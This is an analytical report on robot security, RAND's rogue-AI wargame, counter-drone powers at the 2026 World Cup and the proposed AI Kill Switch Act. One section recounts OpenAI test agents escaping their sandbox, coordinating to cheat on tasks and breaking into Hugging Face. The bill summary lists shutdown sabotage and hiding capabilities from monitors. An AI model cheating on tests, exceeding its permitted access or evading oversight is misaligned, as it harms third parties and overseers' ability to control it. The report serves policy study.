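A maker can protect updates with a digital signature. The maker calculates the signature from the update using a secret key, and each robot checks it with a matching public key. If an intruder changes even one character of the update, the check fails and the robot should refuse it. Signatures would not have prevented either case, because the Unitree attack came through Wi-Fi setup and Azdoufal used the normal message service. They also don't protect against the maker itself or anyone who steals its secret key.

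Giving each robot its own credentials limits what an intruder gains from breaking into one, but only if those credentials work for that robot alone. Unitree's robots shared keys, so they lacked this protection. Shark's vacuums had separate certificates but were still vulnerable, which Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* attributes to servers that failed to restrict what each device could access.

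An off switch should cut power to the motors without relying on software, which an intruder could control. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., researchers found that an intruder on the network of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could shut out the real operator and send commands, including the emergency stop. INCIBE had reported no fix. Barez wants a physical brake that works even when the AI fails, and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Someone has to get close to a robot to press a switch on it, which is much more dangerous with a violent humanoid than with a vacuum.

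Physical limits on a robot's speed, reach and grip are harder for an intruder to remove than software limits, because a hostile update can't make a weak motor stronger. The drawback is that the robot is also weaker when its owner wants it to lift something.

A register of which robots are deployed where would help most once an attack had begun. If officials knew that a hospital had 40 robots with the flawed firmware, they could warn it before the infection reached them. Recorded Future advises companies to track flaws in their robots and plan for taking a fleet offline, including what the stoppage would cost. A national register would be more useful to a government, but a thief could use it to find vulnerable robots, and listing household machines would intrude on their owners' privacy. If an AI system elsewhere were giving the orders, the government would also need the power to shut it down.

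Robot makers often leave known flaws unfixed. A database launched on 2 December 2026 contains 255 flaws specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of these, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An intruder could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in.

### What the law requires in 2026

Some places require parts of these defences by law. Since August 2025, the European Union has required internet-connected radio devices to protect networks and personal data. Manufacturers often comply by following the standard EN 18031, which covers secure updates and access control. DJI says the Romo was certified to that standard and to another for household devices. Certification evidently did not guarantee that DJI's servers would check who owned each robot.

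Britain has banned shared default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024 and requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. The ban does not cover encryption keys like those Unitree's robots shared. EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on most industrial machines but exempts household appliances. The United States requires owners to register most drones but has no comparable national register of humanoid robots or robot vacuum cleaners. RAND's proposed limits on what civilian robots can do have not been adopted.

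The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should close some of these gaps. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027, and they cover both a product and the remote servers it needs to work. Most robots sold before that date will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them.

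## RAND's simulated robot crisis

In October 2025, a month after RAND warned that a software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI, it published the results of an exercise about a similar crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

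Each run took two hours, and players did not have to prepare. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the committee. An expert briefed the players. They then discussed options drawn up by their fictional staffs, and they recommended a course of action to the president. A player in the Treasury's seat represented the department's interests but did not have to imitate any real Treasury secretary.

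The 50 players consisted of seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth had only current and former officials. RAND invited serving officials from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Department of Homeland Security or any robot manufacturer, although the players turned out to need help from both.

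The crisis was set in the near future, in late 2025 or early 2026. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators had established that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, so what had looked like a fleet takeover was now a loss of control. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

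### Why the response depends on who attacked

The players wanted a different response for each possible attacker. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a terrorist group was responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

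Smith and colleagues call the three responses mutually incompatible, but confronting China conflicts with the other two more than they conflict with each other. A coalition against terrorists and an emergency effort against a rogue AI both need Chinese cooperation, so a government could begin talks with China before knowing which of the two it faced. The most urgent question is therefore whether China was responsible for the crisis.

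This simplified example shows how much it helps to know who is responsible. The only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the damage from each combination is scored on an invented scale from 0 to 100. The government takes the same defensive measures in all three rows.

| Response | Damage if China did it | Damage if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Defend and mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
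| Defend and cooperate with China | 80 | 20 |
| Defend only | 45 | 45 |

If p is the probability that China was responsible, the expected damage is 100 − 80p from mobilising, 20 + 60p from cooperating and 45 from defending only. Cooperating is best when p is below about 42%, and mobilising is best when it is above about 69%. Between those figures, the evidence is too weak to justify either, so defending only is best.

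At 50%, knowing the attacker would reduce the expected damage from 45 to 20. But if each day's delay in choosing the right response adds 5 points, waiting for an answer cancels that reduction after five days, and the players took a week to reach theirs.

Fear of another attack makes the problem worse. Players in every run wanted to know what might come next, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. In the example, suppose the threat of further attacks raises the damage from only defending to 55. Only defending is then never the best choice, and mobilising becomes the best one once p exceeds 57%, so a government could risk war at odds only slightly better than even.

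The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible. They named three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The players asked for estimates of the measures' side effects, since isolating a data centre that a hospital relies on, for example, could harm patients. Whoever isolates a machine should also preserve its records, which may help identify the attacker.

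### Which machines to switch off

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were in use across the country or which of them were vulnerable. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. But sectors are broad categories, and to shut down a machine, an official needs to know which one it is, where it is and who runs it.

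The government would need help from the companies that build and operate the machines, whatever legal power it has to order a shutdown. Many robots are imported, so some of those companies are abroad. The players knew of no way to coordinate so many firms at short notice.

They were also unsure whether an off switch would work on a machine that the attacker already controlled. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, as robot security researchers have proposed. Players in two runs were concerned that putting such switches in so many networked products could cause security and civil rights problems.

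Without this information, a government may have to choose between stopping everything and stopping very little. Stopping everything would include water pumps and delivery vehicles that were working normally, and could do more harm than the attack.

### What the players asked for

The table condenses the capabilities and plans that the players requested. RAND does not always record how many runs a request came up in.

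| Request | Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown, with companies' help | Stop dangerous machines and leave the rest running | 4 |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Find the agents' origin or owner, and whether the attack was deliberate | 4 |
| Flexible deterrence | Discourage other states from exploiting the crisis | Not stated |
| A way to counterattack | Disable the rogue AI | 4 |
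| Secure communications | Coordinate when ordinary networks are compromised | 1 |
| Backup systems | Restore services such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
| A back channel to China | Prepare for joint action against a rogue AI | 4 |
| Public messaging plan | Prevent panic and tell people how to help | 2 |
| Diplomatic plan | Organise international cooperation quickly | 4 |
| Infrastructure shutdown plan | Avoid catastrophic effects on residents | Not stated |
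| Plan to continue AI development | Build AI cyberdefences during an attack | 4 |
| Rules of engagement | Guide action against an unfamiliar kind of opponent | Not stated |

Some of these requests conflict. AI for cyberdefence has to run in data centres, which players also wanted to isolate. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area and could also destroy the backup systems and secure communications that players had requested. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) followed up the idea a month later by examining high-altitude pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools as last resorts.

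Players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that civilians could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. They wanted to understand the AI's psychology so they could communicate with it, but it had given them no useful information. These difficulties are why Smith and colleagues emphasize preparation so strongly. They also note that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government may need a standing arrangement with AI laboratories.

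The players' list contains no radar, interceptors or other counter-drone equipment. This fits the scenario, which is much closer to a cyberattack than to a swarm. Smith and colleagues describe AI agents controlling many kinds of machine, but not groups of robots coordinating their movements with one another.

### What the exercise can and cannot show

The exercise is good evidence of gaps in American planning, because experienced officials did not know how to shut down a dangerous fleet. It provides no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because RAND chose the scenario in advance. Smith and colleagues say that they chose to focus on loss of control because the potential harm is so large, and that it is unclear how loss of control might come about. The 26 deaths were part of the script, so they do not indicate how many people hijacked robots could kill.

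RAND's method probably influenced the findings too. Players discussed military options against suspected states and shutting down digital systems, but the scenario already included both possibilities. Notetakers recorded needs that players stated and needs that a discussion only implied. The researchers had also set out to learn what capabilities players wished they had, which was bound to produce a list of gaps.

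Other exercises in the series led to similarly sweeping conclusions. Drawing on 26 games, Sytsma (2026) warns in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* that economic disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has.

The exercise is also a limited guide to what a real committee would do because two-thirds of the players were analysts. It was run only four times, while *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs and 119 participants for a scenario about an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with more suitable players. In each of three countries, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, though their crisis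 involved criminals misusing an AI model rather than a rogue AI.

Scenarios can also make a danger seem better established than it is. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major incident. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied that the news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that serious people are worried enough to rehearse for it. He was criticising the companies and the press, but citing RAND's exercise as proof that a robot insurgency is coming is the same mistake.

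In *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, Valentine (2026) raises a different objection, that advice written years before an incident will usually be wrong or redundant because responders will have much better evidence by then. He thinks wargames are useful when they inform present decisions. By that standard, the most valuable items on the players' list are those that take years to build, such as backup systems and a working relationship with China. Detailed rules of engagement written before anyone has seen the AI are less likely to fit it.

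Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs a way to attribute the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see whether either helps. Comparing runs with and without a capability is a better test of its value than asking players whether they want it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Less than nine months after RAND published its results, a real group of AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

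The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation.

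The intrusion strongly supports RAND's assumption that AI agents can coordinate an attack without human direction. The agents shared tools, sent one another messages and resolved conflicts between their actions. That kind of coordination was missing when one man gained access to 7,000 robot vacuums. However, the agents were exchanging text on computers, and coordinating machines that move among people would be harder.

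The delay in attribution was also close to the week in RAND's script. Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was behind it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found stolen credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped establish that both companies were investigating the same attack.

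It therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion to find the culprit, and the evidence came from two companies' records. This supports the players' view that a government would depend on whoever owns the affected systems. It also shows why they wanted to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government could have mistaken the accident for an American attack during those nine days.

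OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. CNAS (2026) reports Greenblatt's warning that incidents confined to a laboratory's own systems can stay hidden because companies face less pressure to disclose them. If a government never hears about the early signs, better attribution would not help it.

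Hugging Face's investigation supports the request for rapid AI analysis. The company used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

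The intrusion gives much less support to the second turn of RAND's scenario, in which agents spread around the world beyond anyone's control. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Investigators could also read the agents' reasoning to learn why they attacked. RAND's players had no such records and no owner they could ask to switch the AI off.

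The July intrusion did not involve robots. To cause deaths like those in RAND's scenario, the agents would have had to break into vehicles or robots and use them to hurt people. Researchers have found flaws that could allow this in robots already on sale, but there is no public record of AI agents exploiting such flaws on their own initiative.

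## Guarding the 2026 World Cup and who may act against a drone

The United States had more than a year to prepare for the 2026 World Cup and knew the dates and venues in advance, whereas the players in RAND's exercise had two hours to plan against machines they could not locate. Eleven American cities hosted 78 matches between 11 June and 19 July. The government secured money, equipment and a small number of trained officers before the first match. However, it did not publish the rules under which local police could stop drones on their own authority until 1 July, when the tournament was half over.

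### Why stopping a drone was a crime

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can break the same federal laws that protect airliners. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists other obstacles. Jamming can violate laws that protect communications and satellites, and taking over a drone's controls can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Even detecting a drone can be illegal, because using a receiver to read the signals between a drone and its pilot may break the wiretapping laws. Radar, cameras and microphones don't raise this problem, but the law kept local police from using radio receivers, which are the best sensors for finding a pilot.

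In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from these laws when they protect certain sites. The Departments of Defense and Energy also have counter-drone powers, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) reports that stadiums and other venues have asked for federal counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Without that help, local police could watch a drone approach and look for its pilot, but had no legal power to bring it down.

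### What the SAFER SKIES Act changed

The SAFER SKIES Act became law in December 2025 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It lets state, local, tribal and territorial police, and prison authorities, act against a drone that poses a "credible threat" to people, facilities, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons. That list covers almost any place an attacker might choose, so the main limits are on who may act and how. The owner of a stadium or a power station still cannot legally stop a drone, and police cannot hire a contractor to do it.

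The Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, issued jointly with the Justice Department, requires officers who only detect drones to take an online course. Those who stop drones must also pass a two-week residential FBI course in Alabama and hold a drone pilot's certificate. A force must notify federal agencies 30 days before an operation, if feasible, and a senior official must sign a plan. After activating a system to stop a drone, police must tell the FAA within five minutes, or as soon as practicable, and file a report within 48 hours. Knowingly skipping the federal coordination can bring a fine of up to $100,000 per violation.

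The law itself probably allowed the rule to come after the World Cup had started. The U.S. Senate's *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), a stand-alone bill with the same name as the enacted version, gives the departments 180 days to write the rule. If the enacted version kept that deadline, the rule was due on 16 June, five days after the tournament began. The stand-alone bill also ends the local powers on 31 December 2031.

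### Sixty officers and $250 million

Until the rule took effect, the FBI trained state and local officers who then served as temporary federal officers, with federal powers only while they worked under federal supervision. By 1 July its school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was an average of five or six for each US host city, for a tournament that lasted 39 days. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that more people wanted to attend the school than it had room for.

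Funding was easier to supply than staff. The Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded $250 million for counter-drone equipment 25 days after applications closed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) says this was half of a $500 million programme. Kansas City police spent $14 million in federal funding on sensors and jamming "drone guns", according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). The grant runs until September 2028 but does not cover upkeep after that, and CSIS doubts that every host state will keep its equipment and operators ready.

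The crowds limited which weapons could be used. The only physical interceptor that CSIS identifies, made by Fortem, catches a drone in a net and tows it away. Another system, from Sentrycs, reads a drone's control link and uses it to land the drone at a chosen spot, which avoids jamming the airwaves around a stadium full of phones and radios. The Sentrycs system would be of little use against drones that fly themselves, which may have no control link to take over.

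Command varied from city to city. CSIS says the FBI was in direct command in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, while parts of the Department of Homeland Security covered the other eight cities. Yet in Dallas, one of those eight, an FBI official told FedScoop (*Drones in Dallas*, 2026) that the FBI led the joint operations centre. Local police there usually detected a drone first. The FBI then assessed the threat and looked for the pilot, and federal air marshals, who belong to Homeland Security, helped seize the drone. Andrew Giuliani, head of the White House task force for the tournament, told Good Morning America (2026) that the new law allowed local police to "press the button". In Dallas, however, local police did not have the authority to seize drones, according to FedScoop.

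### The Pentagon's joint task force

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the coordinating body that General Ross directs, replaced the Pentagon office that had run the Yuma demonstration. The task force has tested hundreds of systems along the southern border, where it gets regular practice against drug cartels' drones. Before the World Cup, it coordinated the military's part in the defence and, according to UAS Magazine's *U.S. Army, FBI expand counter-drone training ahead of 2026 World Cup*, worked with the FBI to expand police training.

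A commander can judge a drone hostile and act against it on a military base, but the task force does not decide whether to stop one over a stadium. In cities, federal agents and the officers working under them make that decision, and since July certified local police can make it too. The Defense Department can still influence which technologies police use, because it is one of six bodies that maintain the list of those allowed.

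### What the defences caught

Federal agencies had recorded more than 600 incursions into closed airspace by 20 June. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* gives a later count of 1,139 drones detected, more than 300 "mitigated" without force and more than 500 seized. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI had detected more than 1,600 by the end of the tournament. The final official count of seizures was more than 700, including over 90 in Dallas and 59 in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026).

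FBI Director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones", but officers can seize a drone without bringing it down. If DroneDJ's figures for mitigation and seizure cover the same flights, officers must have seized roughly 200 of the first 500 drones without mitigation, most likely by finding the pilots. Dallas police used their own drones to help the FBI find pilots. This is the safest way to end a flight over a crowd if the pilot is nearby and willing to land.

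The totals also leave about 900 detected drones unexplained. Some drones may have flown away before anyone reached their pilots, and the sensors may have counted some twice. The Transportation Department's announcement does not say how many attempts to stop a drone failed or how many drones flew over a stadium.

FedScoop reports no major security incidents at the matches. This is weak evidence that the defences would have stopped an attack, because almost all the pilots appear to have been careless hobbyists. The 1,600 detections also average fewer than four per city per day. Even allowing for busier match days, that tested the officers' stamina much more than their ability to handle many drones at once.

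On 16 June prosecutors unsealed charges against five men accused of plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. An Iran-linked group claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video feeds, but a cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was marketing footage from 2024.

The clearest failures were in preparation. In May, Homeland Security warned that uncoordinated systems could interfere with one another and leave gaps in coverage. CSIS says the systems were still not fully integrated when the matches began. *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (Teale, 2026) reports that some found the rollout "chaotic" at times, though experts thought it had made cities pay more attention to their airspace.

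### One alert, from detection to action

Suppose a match is played in early July, after the rule has taken effect. City police operate their own counter-drone system, and the FBI coordinates the defence. A radio receiver first detects a drone 3 kilometres from the stadium, flying towards it at 20 metres per second, so it would arrive in 150 seconds. The timings below are invented, but they fit the decision window of roughly 90 seconds that officials gave for the tournament.

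| Time | Distance | Step | Who decides | Possible cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3,000 m | Notice the signal | Detection officer | Many harmless signals nearby |
| 0:20 | 2,600 m | Check it with radar and a camera | Detection officer | Another agency controls the camera |
| 0:35 | 2,300 m | Rule out authorised aircraft | Airspace monitor | A police drone is missing from the list |
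| 0:50 | 2,000 m | Judge whether the threat is credible | Certified operator | The drone's purpose is unclear |
| 1:05 | 1,700 m | Warn the pilot and send a ground team | Certified operator and team leader | The pilot's location is unknown |
| 1:20 | 1,400 m | Compare the threat with the risk of acting | Certified operator | People are below the drone |
| 1:30 | 1,200 m | Try to take over the drone | Certified operator | The system does not recognise the model |
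| 1:45 | 900 m | If that fails, launch a net | Certified operator | The net interceptor is not ready |

The operator at the controls makes the most important decisions. A police chief may order the operator to wait, but may not order a shot if the operator thinks that the threat is not credible or that acting would be disproportionate. The force also can't punish an operator for refusing in good faith. Operators can act faster because they don't have to telephone a superior for permission. But inaction is more likely when the chief and the operator disagree, because either can prevent a shot.

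Most of the delay comes from identifying the drone. Federal paperwork adds little, because the FAA can be notified after the action. If the drone in the example flew at 100 kilometres an hour, it would arrive in 108 seconds. An operator who used the full 90 seconds to decide would then have 18 seconds to stop it.

The delay could be much longer at a place nobody had planned to defend. When there is an imminent risk to human life, the rule lets police act first and notify federal agencies within two hours, but only if their force already has certified operators and authorised equipment. Officers with only the detection certificate may not interfere with a drone in flight, a ban the rule calls "absolute". They have to call for help and clear people out of the way. On 1 July, only 46 agencies had certified operators, so police in nearly every American town would have had to do the same.

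### Thirty drones, or several cities

The rule requires evidence that the specific aircraft an officer wants to stop poses a current risk. Judging 30 drones at ten seconds each would take five minutes, twice the time available. A sensible operator would treat the group as a single threat. The rule lists entering closed airspace and approaching a protected site as warning signs, and 30 drones doing both together would be unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Police should settle how to judge a group in training, so that an operator doesn't have to work it out during an attack.

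Quicker decisions alone would not stop all 30 drones in the earlier saturation example. The weapon there, which needs ten seconds per drone, would stop six if the decision to fire took 90 seconds and 15 if the operator fired immediately. CSIS mentions no microwave weapons at the stadiums, and a net catches one drone at a time.

The shortage of operators would matter in an attack on several cities, because sixty people spread across a continent cannot reinforce one another within minutes. Police may help a neighbouring force only under a written agreement that sets out who is responsible for what. But letting local operators decide would help greatly, because eleven cities could defend themselves at the same time without waiting for Washington.

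Washington could warn the cities that the attackers had not yet reached, though privacy rules complicate this slightly. Police may pass radar tracks and camera images to the owner of a refinery, but may share intercepted control signals only for limited purposes, such as investigating a crime. A phone call saying that drones are attacking stadiums would not break these rules, but someone has to know whom to call. At a planning exercise in January, Rear Admiral Gregory Newkirk of Northern Command, which coordinates the military's work on drones at home, said he wanted to avoid agencies "looking around the room" for the person who decides.

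Some decisions would remain national, such as whether to stop civil flights across the country or call off matches that had not started. These could take much longer than 90 seconds without slowing the defence of any one stadium.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany began with a stricter separation between soldiers and police. In 2006 its Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers. A drone has no passengers, so that objection does not apply, but the constitution still limits what soldiers may do inside the country.

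After drone sightings closed Munich Airport in October 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill giving the Federal Police explicit powers to stop drones, including by shooting them down. In November the cabinet approved a change to the Aviation Security Act so that soldiers helping the police could use force against a drone to prevent an especially serious disaster. A joint drone defence centre for federal police, state police and the armed forces opened in Berlin in December. The 16 states do most of Germany's policing, so the centre addresses the same question as Newkirk's exercise.

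Britain concentrated on protecting military bases. Since 2021, its police have been able to order a pilot to land a drone, which helps with a careless hobbyist but not with an attacker. In October 2025, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that soldiers would get the power to shoot down drones threatening bases. The government included new powers for defence personnel in the Armed Forces Bill in January 2026.

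The American change does the most to protect a crowded stadium, because it lets the police who are already there act against drones. Germany's plan can bring in heavier military equipment, but the police would not have time to request it from the armed forces if drones were launched from a nearby truck. The British bill would let a military base respond faster, but it would do little to protect a football ground.

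### Objections to wider powers

Critics of wider powers can point out that a drone is often a journalist's or protester's camera. The American rule bars police from using their powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their right to free speech, and from counting protected speech as evidence of a threat. But flying in closed airspace may count, and the authorities decide which airspace to close. In 2014 the FAA restricted flights over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and recordings obtained by the Associated Press showed that local police wanted to keep news helicopters away. Under a similar restriction today, a news crew's drone could meet one of the tests for a threat just by flying there.

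Intercepting signals is another concern, because a receiver may have to read those of every drone in range to find the dangerous one. Police must delete signals from harmless drones after assessing them, and other control signals within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a criminal case. They must also keep a record of each use of their powers for six years, and federal auditors can inspect these records. The public will find them harder to check, because under the rule, police must protect sensitive operational details from public-records requests as far as the law allows.

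Pilots of crewed aircraft have reason to worry about jamming and falling drones. The Department of Homeland Security requires police to coordinate with the FAA in advance, to check for authorised aircraft before acting, and to hold back if stopping a drone would be more dangerous than the drone. The five-minute notice is the weakest of these safeguards, because an airliner approaching to land at 70 metres per second covers 21 kilometres in that time, and air traffic controllers could learn of the jamming after the aircraft had flown through it. The laser shot near El Paso in February, which officials had not coordinated with the FAA, shows that advance coordination can fail even between federal agencies.

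Mobile phone companies have raised a similar objection. On 2 July the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* announced several measures to help police use counter-drone equipment. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its actions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that FCC staff departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming. To prevent interference, the rule requires experts to evaluate each radio system before it goes on the list of approved systems. But until the list covers a type of equipment, police may use any model of that type once they have the right training and the federal coordination is complete.

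Congress may soon consider giving companies powers to act against drones. The SAFER SKIES reports to Congress must assess whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how to extend powers to its owners. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Emerging Drone Threats and the Security of America's Critical Infrastructure*, a hearing scheduled for 10 December 2026, lists four witnesses, two representing fuel and gas pipeline companies and two representing the drone industry. A refinery's own guards could start using counter-drone equipment sooner than the police, but their employer would have an interest in keeping away drones that carry cameras.

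## Emergency powers over AI systems

The powers that American police gained for the World Cup apply to drones that officers can find in the sky. If an AI system in a distant data centre is directing the drones, a government may also want to shut down that system, but the United States has no law written specifically for doing so.

Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, proposed a plan for emergency powers over AI systems in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the State Department commissioned. Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies and AI laboratories. They feared that someone would turn a powerful AI system into a weapon, or that its developers would lose control of it.

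Three of the plan's proposals concern emergencies. Officials would agree in advance on indicators that warn of an AI incident and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Congress would define emergency powers for "dangerous and fast-moving AI-related incidents" that could do irreversible harm to national security. The plan also introduces a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Its example regulations aim for a timeline of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Regulators would adjust that target to give contingency planners the lead time they need. Eighteen months is long enough to write a plan, but an attack by small drones may be over in fifteen minutes, so the emergency powers would have to exist beforehand.

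The report carries a notice that its views are not those of the State Department, and there is no public record of the department adopting the plan. Congress has not created the licensing agency the report called for. Later in 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues also urged the federal government to prepare for AI emergencies, borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The idea of emergency powers reached Congress in July 2026 with the support of Mark Beall. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* identifies him as a co-founder and former chief executive of Gladstone.

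### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two events prompted the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In June 2026 the government used export controls to temporarily block new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors describe this as an awkward use of an export law against models with advanced hacking abilities. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

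The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

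- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

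Only the second requires harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require risk. Read literally, it could include an AI office assistant that moves files without being asked. The main protection against absurd uses is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the incident.

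The test is strict about timing, because the incident must already have happened. Neither a credible risk of an incident nor evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is enough for an order. The bill therefore might not have authorised the action against Anthropic's models, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents it as a remedy for that case. The bill might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exemption for red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But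 the bill also exempts "other structured testing" and doesn't define it.

The Secretary could give orders only to large AI companies. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore sell a very capable model for months before the law applied to it. A model could also drop below the computing threshold if cloud prices fell. If they halved, $150 million of computing would cost $75 million. The department would revise both definitions every year, which could close such gaps.

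A company that received an order might have to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut the system down. It would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

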